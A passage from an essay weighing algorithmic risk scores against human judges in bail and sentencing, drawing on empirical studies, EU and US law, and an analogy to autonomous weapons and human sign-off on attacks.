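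The objection has less force against the main New York forecast, because courts record missed hearings themselves. But missed hearings are an imperfect measure too, since they include people who forgot the date or could not leave work as well as people who fled. A court may be justified in jailing someone who fled, while a reminder might be enough for the others. A prediction of absence alone does not show which response is appropriate.

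Judges have the same problem, because they read the same arrest records and rarely know which missed court dates had an innocent explanation. This is a reason to distrust both the judge and the machine, and a critic who wants to keep the judge would have to show that judges correct for uneven policing. A score adds another danger, because a number like 6 per cent can look like a measurement of the person when it partly reflects how the police behave.

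### Aims that the forecast leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of attendance would not settle who should be in jail, because a judge might care about other things. Kleinberg and colleagues considered two of them, violent crime and racial inequality, and found that their simulated court could reduce both along with missed court dates. This finding answers the objection for aims that researchers can measure, but it is less convincing for others, such as sparing a defendant who cares for small children.

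Youth is a harder example because young people tend to reoffend more, so a score counts youth against them, while a judge may think it a reason for leniency. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a study of sentencing in Virginia in which strictly following a risk tool would have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to other people's. That is a drawback only if leniency towards the young is a good aim, as many people think it is. But the Virginia judges also considered defendants' gender and race, which are better left out.

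A court can write its legitimate aims into the rule instead of leaving them to each judge. For example, it could tolerate a higher risk from defendants under 21, but it would have to state that exception publicly and accept more missed hearings. Judges who make such exceptions privately avoid that scrutiny, and their exceptions may differ from one judge to another.

The New York simulation also treats the choice as jail or release, but judges usually decide whether to set bail and how much. A defendant who can pay goes home, while one who cannot may stay in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) raises the further question of what bail itself changes. Bail might persuade a defendant to return to court because he would otherwise lose his money, or it might only punish him for being poor. The court cannot tell which is true from a forecast of how he would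 behave if released without bail.

### Whether lay people or simple rules do as well

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people recruited online predicted reoffending almost as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in American courts. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that Dressel and Farid paid 400 people to read short descriptions of 50 real defendants each and say who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time, and COMPAS 65 per cent.

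Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got much the same result: people were 64 per cent accurate and COMPAS 65 per cent. They then varied the conditions. In the original experiment, participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. The descriptions also listed just five facts, all of them relevant. Because 48 per cent of the defendants had been rearrested, overestimating the risk of rearrest reduced accuracy only a little.

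Only 11 per cent of defendants were rearrested for violent crime, and COMPAS predicted correctly 89 per cent of the time whether a defendant would be. Participants were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it, because they overestimated the danger even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were. Since predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been as accurate as COMPAS, Lin and colleagues also tested how well people and models ranked defendants by risk. In one set of records with fuller descriptions, the half whom participants ranked riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who reoffended, against the 50 per cent expected from chance. An existing tool's riskiest half contained 74 per cent, and that of the researchers' own model contained 80 per cent.

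Unlike these participants, judges have experience and see the defendant in person. But judges also get less feedback than the participants who did well, and more irrelevant information. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect judges to match a good model.

*Psychological AI* describes a method that predicts who will miss court by selecting a few facts, estimating their weights and rounding the weights. COMPAS uses more than 130 variables that its owner does not disclose. If a short list of points predicts as well as a secret formula, a court should use the short list, so that the defendant can check the arithmetic, as a liver patient can. This is an objection to buying complicated software but not to replacing the judge's forecast, since the short list may also beat the judge.

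Judges may themselves rely on a short list of facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites 2001 research by Dhami and Ayton, which found that bail decisions in the United Kingdom fitted a model in which judges checked a few facts in a fixed order. If many hearings work this way, defendants often get less of the consideration that critics want to protect than those critics suppose. The same paper describes a rigid schedule, an older and cruder formula than a risk score, that made release for minor offences depend on whether the defendant could pay. It kept many poor defendants in jail until a decree changed the rules.

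### Conflicting measures of fairness

The dispute over race and COMPAS is partly about what fairness means. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) reports that the company selling COMPAS defends the score as about equally accurate for every racial group, even though outcomes based on it differ by race. The centre adds that equal accuracy shows the tool is unbiased only if the formula also leaves out race and any factor so closely tied to race that it serves as a substitute.

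A risk score can be equally accurate for two groups and still lead to unequal outcomes. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 defendants. In both groups, 70 per cent of those the score labels high-risk are arrested again, as are 30 per cent of those it labels low-risk, so each label indicates the same chance of rearrest in either group. In total, 500 people in group A and 400 in group B will be arrested again.

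| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 250 |
| High-risk and arrested again | 350 | 175 |
| High-risk and not arrested again | 150 | 75 |
| Low-risk and arrested again | 150 | 225 |
| Low-risk and not arrested again | 350 | 525 |
| Correct forecasts | 70% | 70% |
| Share of those not arrested again whom the score labelled high-risk | 30% | 12.5% |

The score correctly classifies 700 people in each group. But among people who would have stayed out of trouble, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to be labeled high-risk, and so more than twice as likely to be jailed if the court jails everyone with that label.

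Better programming cannot remove the conflict as long as the two groups have different arrest rates and the forecasts are imperfect. To equalise the last row, the court would have to treat the same score differently depending on the defendant's group. And if group A's higher arrest rate comes from heavier policing, as in the two neighbourhoods, the equal accuracy in the table is misleading.

Kleinberg and colleagues also tested a measure of fairness that required Black and Hispanic defendants to make up no larger a share of those jailed than of all defendants. Missed court dates then fell by 23.0 per cent instead of 24.7, so in that city this kind of fairness only slightly reduced the gain. It does not guarantee other kinds of fairness, because a court can jail the right proportion of a group and still choose the wrong people within it.

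Judges face this conflict too. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the random assignment of judges to estimate how likely white and Black defendants in New York were to miss court or be arrested if released. Two-thirds of the gap in release rates came from judges treating white and Black defendants of equal risk differently. They found evidence both of racial bias and of judges using race as a rough guide to risk. An auditable score may also be unfair, but a court can choose which kind of unfairness to reduce, state the rule and measure the result, which it cannot do with the separate habits of several hundred judges.

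### Trials with real defendants

All the New York results come from old records. Researchers have since run trials in working courts, using the Public Safety Assessment, a standard score that many American courts give to judges at bail hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses one such trial, in which the judge saw the score in a randomly chosen set of cases. The judge decided against its recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases. The paper also estimates that the score, deciding alone, would have sorted defendants worse than the judge did.

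That finding seems to contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, but the two studies tested different scores in different places. Kleinberg's team fitted a flexible model to New York's own records, whereas the Public Safety Assessment is a checklist designed for many courts. The studies therefore don't establish that judges beat algorithms, or that the New York results apply to whatever risk score a county buys.

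*Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial in Utah to assess the same instrument and to try to improve it. The data include all the information available to the judge when she decided, which makes it much less likely that she knew something they omitted. The paper also sets out to weigh how a decision affects a defendant, as well as how risky he is. To know whether using a score would lead it to jail fewer defendants, a court needs this kind of evidence, gathered with the score it plans to use and under current bail law.

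## Whether a defendant is owed a human judge

Suppose a court gathers this evidence and finds that using the score would send fewer people to jail than its judges do, with no rise in missed hearings or new arrests, and would treat Black and white defendants of equal risk alike. Some people would still want a human judge, usually on the grounds that a defendant has a claim to individual judgment (not treatment as a member of a statistical class), a hearing, reasons, and a chance to contest the result. A machine might satisfy only some of these claims, but human judges do not always satisfy them all either.

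### A judge with a coin and a judge with a bias

A human judge could greet each defendant by name, listen politely, and then toss a fair coin in her chambers to choose between release and jail. The toss would be unbiased, but nothing the defendant said could affect the outcome, she would have no reason to give him, and he would have nothing to dispute on appeal. If people object to this judge, they want more than for the person deciding to be human.

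Most defendants would probably prefer a careful judge to a coin toss even in the hardest cases, where the evidence is so evenly balanced that the judge is right only half the time. The coin is equally accurate in those cases, so inaccuracy can't be their only objection to it. They want the decision to depend on something about them.

Another judge thinks hard about each case and gives reasons she believes, but she finds the same record more threatening when the defendant is Black. Suppose that she and a risk score each get 300 of 1,000 decisions wrong. Her mistakes fall mainly on Black defendants who would have come back to court, while the score's mistakes are spread evenly. Most people would think she does worse, although the two are equally accurate. If she jails six in ten of the Black defendants who would have come back, they would be better off with the coin, which would jail fewer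 of them.

Neither a risk score nor the coin has any regard for the defendant, but the score depends on facts about him. Arrest records can also introduce the second judge's bias into the score, so a court has to test for it.

### Being judged as an individual

A risk score for a man with three missed court dates is based on what other people with similar records did. If the court jails him, he can complain that he is being held because of what strangers did.

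Eric Loomis made a similar complaint in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because the scores described groups and partly because the company kept its formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, but said that a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reads this as requiring a human judge to take part in bail decisions too, although the case was about a sentence.

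Huq doubts that the claim to individual judgment can support a right to a human decision. Judges generalise too, since a judge who expects a man with three missed court dates to miss a fourth is relying on how such people tend to behave. An algorithm can also consider individual facts. Governments require seat belts and vaccines based on evidence about whole populations, and Huq sees no obvious reason why such evidence would be inadequate for predictions in bail and parole. The comparison with seat belts is weak, because everyone has to wear one, whereas jail is imposed on one person and harms that person far more.

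Huq thinks the claim has more force when a court decides what somebody did in the past. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who knows only this can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now, but someone who sees blue has evidence that would probably have been different if the screen were red. Courts want that second kind of evidence before they blame anyone. If they convicted a man because 90 per cent of men like him were guilty, the evidence against him would be the same whether or not he had broken the law, so the threat of conviction would not deter him.

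Huq thinks this objection does not apply to bail, because bail depends on a forecast. But a score that counts youth against defendants has a similar fault, because a young man can do nothing to lower that part of it. A court could limit the score to the defendant's own conduct, though the forecasts might get worse. It would be harder to stop a judge from noticing a defendant's age.

### Being heard

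The score may also lack a relevant fact, such as a sister's promise to drive the defendant to court, which a judge can learn by asking him. There are also reasons besides accuracy to value a hearing. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia 2022) cites the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who thought that courts differ from other institutions because the affected person takes part by presenting proofs and arguments. It also cites the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thought that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them.

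A machine could in principle provide one part of a hearing, the chance for the defendant's words to change the outcome. Engineers could build one that revises its forecast in response to his statement about his sister, though a score that uses a fixed list of facts cannot do this. Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills needed for fact-finding and differs from human judges in kind, not degree. Researchers could test part of this claim by comparing how well machines and judges spot false statements. Better performance would not answer the objection in The Nation (2026) that robot judges only compute and cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument.

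Human judges often treat defendants with little dignity too. Huq points out that in a crowded system, a powerful stranger may rank the defendant within moments, air their faults in public and perhaps take a dislike to them. He thinks an impersonal machine might protect dignity better. That is plausible for some people, but his examples, a chatbot therapist and dating algorithms, don't involve people facing jail.

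Other people want a decision-maker who can bend the rules. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops held in 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants thought AI applied rigid criteria and was largely incapable of morally complex judgments. The paper calls what they found missing "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria. Opinions may have changed now that people can argue with a fluent chatbot. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. A judge who can bend the rules can also do so to a defendant's disadvantage.

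### Receiving reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation, which she bases on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People who live under powerful institutions need to know the rules so they can plan around them and protest when the rules are unfair or wrongly applied. A defendant who knows that missed court dates count against him has a reason to attend. If the court counted a date he missed because he was in hospital, he can object.

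This argument applies equally to human and machine decisions, so it does not favour human judges. A short public list of points would meet Vredenburgh's standard better than an experienced judge's hunch, but COMPAS would not meet it because its formula is secret.

Huq notes that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when a trial judge overrules an objection or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He thinks that requiring reasons for everything would leave the state unable to function. That is true, but a government can skip reasons for minor rulings and still owe them to people it jails. He also argues that an algorithm has reasons behind it, because its designers chose what to predict and which data to use. Those choices may justify the system, but a defendant cannot learn from them which facts put him in jail.

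A judge's stated reasons may not be her real ones, and a biased judge may not know this. Machines that write prose can have the same fault. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and for a human referee to sign them, to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would receive an explanation, but it might not describe how the system reached its result. A points-based system avoids this problem because its published calculation fully determines the decision.

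### Contesting the decision

European law comes closest to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

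A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposed. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice made a similar tactic harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman refused by a lender wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA said that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that an Austrian customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how a company had used her data in an automated credit check, which had prevented her from getting a phone contract for 10 euros a month. A mathematical formula would not be enough.

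These rulings do not directly help a defendant, because the regulation excludes criminal proceedings. A separate EU directive for police and criminal courts has a similar rule, which lets national law authorise automated decisions if the person can obtain human intervention. If the Court applied the SCHUFA reasoning there, a judge who almost always followed a score might not count as the decision-maker.

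Huq opposes giving every individual a right to a human decision, although he concedes that cases like Catherine Taylor's support one. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error, and one conscientious official found the mistake. Huq answers that people with weak cases will also appeal, and that officials cannot easily tell them apart from people like Taylor. He also cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool's predictions less accurate by overriding them.

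Suppose a court jails 200 defendants because of their scores, of whom 160 would have missed court and 40 would have come back. All 200 appeal to a judge, who frees 20 of the 40 but also 40 of the 160. She has corrected 20 errors and made 40 new ones, so total errors rise from 40 to 60. The appeal is still worth having if jailing someone for weeks who would have come back is more than twice as bad as a missed hearing. A court could also limit appeals to mistakes in the record, which would have saved Taylor without anyone second-guessing the forecast.

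Huq would replace the right to a human decision with "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would make governments test their systems and correct bad data. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the existing right has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity, and wants the law to support human agency in other ways. Testing protects future defendants, but it does little for a man already in jail because of somebody else's record. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, therefore want an individual right to contest decisions as well as regulation of whole systems. People can use that right only if they can discover the error. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, warn that opaque systems make unfair treatment harder to detect,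 prove and contest.

A computer can recalculate a defendant's score once someone corrects his record. If he objects that the rule itself is unfair, he needs people with the authority to change it, but they don't have to be the people who apply it to him.

### How fair people find machine judges

In 2020 Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who loses a dispute over a camera refund, is refused bail on a drugs charge, or gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Each participant read one version, in which a human or an algorithm decided, with or without a hearing, and in a way the man could or could not follow. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average they rated it 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided. The gap did not differ detectably between the refund and the manslaughter sentence.

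In 2021 the researchers repeated the bail scenario with 5,086 people. The algorithm's rating was 0.58 points lower than the human's. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points on average and an understandable decision by 0.30, so an algorithm that offered both was rated about the same as a human who offered neither.

Offering a hearing or an explanation lets the algorithm catch up with the judge only if the judge doesn't offer the same. In the bail study, a hearing raised the human's rating by about 0.36 points and the algorithm's by 0.23, a difference that could be due to chance. When both offered a hearing, the human was still ahead by about 0.65 points.

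The researchers also estimated what explained the gap. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 per cent of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, the sense that the judge understood John for 12 per cent, and the sense that John had a voice for only 2 per cent. The stories described both decision-makers as highly accurate, so some participants evidently did not believe this about the algorithm. The estimates rely on statistical assumptions that the researchers say nobody can verify, but they suggest that a proven record might make machine judges more acceptable. Participants were also judging a stranger's case from a few paragraphs, and a real defendant might care more about having a voice.

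Adding a human can also close the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 people, including cases where a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The gap disappeared even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation, although it only narrowed among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people rated hybrid decisions much like human ones. These results give reason to worry about "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad algorithm look legitimate. A judge who decided by tossing a coin might also get good ratings from people who did not know, so ratings are poor evidence of what a defendant is owed.

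### What keeping the judge costs

In the New York simulation, using the score reduced the number of people jailed by up to 419 for every 1,000 the judges jailed. If a court's judges jail 1,000 of 4,000 defendants for an average of 30 days each, keeping the judges could mean 12,570 more days in jail, or about three days for each of the 4,000 defendants. On these figures, anyone who refuses the score purely because it wrongs defendants has to think that being judged by it is worse, on average, than three days in jail.

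That comparison is fairer to the people concerned than the one in the district, where refusing the machines harms civilians to spare fighters an indignity. Defendants would suffer the indignity of being scored, but as a group they would also spend less time in jail. Most of them could reasonably accept the score, though not those who would be jailed because of it when a judge would have released them.

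A court can instead use the gain in accuracy to reduce crime. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which found that relying on a model instead of judges could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20 to 10 per cent. If the estimate is right, for every 1,000 such defendants released, about 100 more would reoffend when judges decide than when the model does. The dignity of the accused does not obviously outweigh the claims of those offenders' victims.

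Leaving sentencing to judges' discretion can lead to unequal treatment. American federal judges once had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple formula, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. One study that Huq cites found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could serve six months longer. Some studies also found that racial gaps grew. Huq does not claim that the old system was good, and a formula can be consistently too severe. Nor does he want machines to settle moral questions, which sentencing raises much more than predicting whether a defendant will appear in court does. A defendant therefore has a stronger claim to a human judge at sentencing than at a bail hearing.

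Courts can also correct their mistakes while the person is still alive, which is impossible once a machine has killed a fighter. A court could use the score to release low-risk defendants within an hour of arrest, and a judge could hear the others the next day, with the score's reasons available to both sides. The court can therefore keep some of the score's accuracy and meet some of the defendant's claims, while the commander has to choose almost entirely one or the other. The chance to correct mistakes also reduces the harm of keeping the judge, since people she jails wrongly can appeal, although an appeal cannot give back the days they spent in jail or the jobs they lost while waiting.

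## Human sign-off and other mixed designs

An obvious compromise is human sign-off, in which the machine makes a recommendation and a person must approve it. In the district, software would identify a man as a fighter, but no weapon would fire until an officer agreed. In court, a judge would have to sign every order that followed from a risk score. But the officer adds his own judgment only if he sometimes overrules the software, and when he does, he may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

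Suppose the software sorts men into fighters and civilians and gets 5 in every 100 wrong. The officer overrides *k* of the 100 answers and is right in a share *p* of those overrides. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or creates one. He removes *pk* errors and adds (1 − *p*)*k*, which leaves 5 + *k*(1 − 2*p*). If he overrides ten answers and is right about three, he corrects three errors and makes seven, so 9 remain. His review reduces errors only if *p* exceeds one half, and at exactly one half the total stays at 5.

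This is a demanding standard because an accurate machine leaves few errors to find. If the software makes only five errors in 100 cases, an officer who overrides more than ten of its answers must be wrong in most of his overrides, however able he is. Suppose he would get 90 in 100 right alone, his errors are unrelated to the software's, and he always follows his own opinion. He would catch about 4.5 of the software's five errors but reject about 9.5 of its 95 correct answers, leaving 10 errors, as many as he would have made without it. To gain from the machine, he has to defer to it when he is unsure, which makes the decision less his own.

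A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can still reduce errors if he sometimes has information it lacks and can tell when he does. For example, an officer who knows that a listed barracks is now a school, and overrides only the machine's two wrong answers about it, reduces the errors from five to three.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures the effects of overrides by bail judges in a large American city. The judges received an algorithm's risk score with a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and could overrule the recommendation for any reason. The data cover 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, which the court assigned almost at random among 62 judges. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations, releasing 54 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm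 would have detained and detaining 12 per cent of those it would have released. Defendants who could not pay their bail count as detained.

A judge may override a score because she wants to release more people, not because she forecasts differently. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how the 80 per cent with the lowest scores would have behaved. Nobody can see what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

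On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, so about two more per 100 defendants missed court or were arrested again. Because the comparison holds the number of people in jail constant, the judges also jailed about two more per 100 defendants who would have come to court and not been arrested again.

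Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69 per cent (plausibly anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all) did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The other tenth beat the algorithm and tended to be fairer to non-white defendants. Years of experience did not predict who these judges were, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

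A court could therefore let only its proven judges override the score, but it would need much longer records because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy.

The defendants got little in return for this loss of accuracy. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions. If defendants are owed a human judge because a person can listen to them, these hearings rarely met that obligation.

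### Advice that changes little

The statistician Kosuke Imai and his colleagues ran the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that found a judge sorted defendants better than the Public Safety Assessment would have alone. The judge chose between demanding cash bail and releasing the defendant on a signed promise to return. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 76 per cent when the judge had. The share of defendants facing cash bail rose only from 25.2 to 25.6 per cent.

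*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found that showing the judge the score did not significantly improve accuracy. Following the score alone would have meant demanding cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. When the outcome measured is missed hearings, the data favour the judge for anyone who thinks a needless demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found suggestive evidence that the score led the judge to spare some women needlessly harsh decisions and to be stricter with men rated as risky.

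Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

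Judges may also follow a score for reasons unrelated to the defendant. The economist Alex Albright compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that, in marginal cases, recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. One explanation is that a judge who follows the advice can expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, though defendants' behaviour changed little. Human sign-off gives the defendant little consideration when the judge signs to protect herself.

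### When a person and a machine decide together

Outside the courts, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and teams of both on the same task. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), a medium to large gain, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so most of these experiments tested something close to sign-off.

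The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the team beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. The AI also identified birds with 73 per cent accuracy, but people scored 81 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

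That is a problem for anyone who hopes sign-off will settle the dispute about the district, because the dispute arises only when the machine is better. Adding a reviewer would then probably lose some of the gain, but not all of it. If machines with sign-off killed 23 civilians there, they would kill seven fewer than the crews and three more than the machines alone.

If the officer really judges all 223 deaths, sign-off avoids the 220 deaths by machine decision that would otherwise occur, but three more people die. This is justified if the wrong in each of those 220 deaths is worth at least about 1.4 per cent of a death, compared with 4.5 per cent for the crews. If he considers only one death in ten and approves the rest by reflex, sign-off avoids only about 19 deaths by machine decision, and the threshold rises above 15 per cent. Anyone who accepts sign-off on grounds of dignity therefore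 has to care a great deal about how long the officer has to look at each case.

The results of these experiments varied widely, and few of the experiments resembled a battle or a courtroom. Showing people an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference to team performance. In more recent work, people both accept wrong AI answers and reject correct ones. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect lies with help from a model that was right 90 per cent of the time. They were right 76 per cent of the time, but would have been right about 89 per cent of the time if they had followed the model.

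*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which the model had low confidence, where a human check should matter most. Seeing the model's suggestions made people 17.4 percentage points more accurate on items it got right, but did not significantly improve their accuracy on items it got wrong. People were only slightly able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones, adopting 77 per cent of the former and 61 per cent of the latter.

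### Meaningful human control

Campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch defines the weapons it wants banned as those that select and engage targets without such control. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude officers who approve attacks without reviewing them, but it does not settle whether a person must approve each attack.

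*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions for real oversight. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human's reasons, and tracing requires that behaviour to lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Suppose a commander orders his machines to attack only people who are firing, knows how they might fail, and can recall them. If they behave as he intended, he arguably meets both conditions without approving any particular killing. An officer who approves 200 proposals an hour from software he doesn't understand probably meets neither.

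On this reading, meaningful control ensures that the killings serve human purposes and that somebody answers for them, but not that anyone has considered the victim. Asaro's treaty would therefore still forbid the commander's machines, so two governments could both endorse meaningful human control and disagree about whether the machines may enter the district.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets rules for human oversight of civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some that police and courts use. Once those rules apply, developers must build the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before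 anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act does not cover weapons.

Article 14 lets reviewers override the system but does not require their overrides to be right more than half the time. The judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied were trained in the scoring system and free to reject its advice, and most of them still made decisions worse when they overrode it. A regulator who cared about accuracy would also want courts to record every override and its outcome, which would at least give an estimate of *p* for the defendants whom judges released.

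The United States uses a looser standard for weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, so the directive does not require a person in the loop. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, although some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. The directive would not forbid the machines in the district in principle, but the officials would have to approve them, and commanders would still have to follow the law of war.

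### Giving people a narrower job

A reviewer who can change any answer can add errors of every kind. An army could instead let its officers cancel an attack but never order one that the machine had not proposed. Suppose an officer vetoes 30 attacks in the district, six on civilians whom the machine had mistaken for fighters and 24 on real fighters. His *p* is only 0.2, so the total number of errors rises by 18. But his vetoes save six civilians and let 24 fighters escape, so the veto is worth having if killing a civilian is more than four times as bad as letting a fighter go. If it is *c* times as bad, the veto helps whenever *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *c*).

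The value of *c* is limited, because escaped fighters may kill people later or force the army to attack again. A veto that spares too many fighters could therefore lead to civilian deaths.

The bail figures also give some support to a rule that judges may overrule a score only in the defendant's favour. Defendants whom the judges released against the algorithm's advice missed court or were arrested again 14.8 percentage points more often than those released in line with it. Their rate was about 29 per cent, so about seven in ten of them neither missed court nor were arrested again. The judges also detained people in about 3,800 cases where the advice was to release them. Angelova and colleagues estimate that only 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released. For most of those detentions to be right, the judges would have had to pick out people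 more than three times as risky as average, and they showed little sign of that skill. The rule would have kept those people out of jail, but some of them would have missed hearings or been arrested again.

A veto fits Leveringhaus's account of why human agency matters, since someone can still choose not to shoot. It doesn't satisfy Asaro, because the attack goes ahead if the officer does nothing, so it may happen without anyone having considered the victim. A veto also requires the machine to wait long enough for a person to think.

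In another design, the officer records whether he thinks a man is a fighter before he sees the software's answer, so he can't simply copy it. The army attacks only if both identify the man as a fighter. If the software misjudges 5 civilians in 100, the officer misjudges 10, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one civilian in 200. If the error rates for fighters are the same, about 14 or 15 in 100 would escape attack.

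In practice, the officer's errors and the machine's are seldom unrelated. Smoke can confuse both an officer and a camera, and the officer and the machine may rely on the same outdated database, as with the school in Minab. Still, of the mixed designs, this one comes closest to giving each target a person's regard as well as the machine's accuracy. It satisfies Asaro if the officer has enough time and information. But it gives up much of the machine's speed, and it puts soldiers back in danger if the officer has to be close enough to see the target.

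People can also make their decisions beforehand. A commander could limit the machines to certain streets, hours and kinds of conduct, then let them operate without review. No reviewer would interfere when the machines were right, and the limits could exclude situations in which they tend to fail. In the version of the district where the machines mistake labourers' tools for rifles, a rule against firing at anyone who has not fired first might save most of the 12 labourers. But Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task in advance, and the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

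Rules set in advance satisfy those who, like Skerker and colleagues, read Nagel as asking whether an attack responds to something the victim has done. They also give the victim's side someone to hold responsible, much as a committee answers for the transplant list. Heyns would still object, because no one considers whether the particular victim might be an exception to the rule.

### Machines that may attack only objects

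A state could let machines attack missiles, radar emitters and unoccupied equipment, but leave attacks on people to humans. The International Committee of the Red Cross supports a similar legal distinction. According to A News, after the Geneva conference of November 2026 it urged states to adopt a binding instrument prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and restricting all others.

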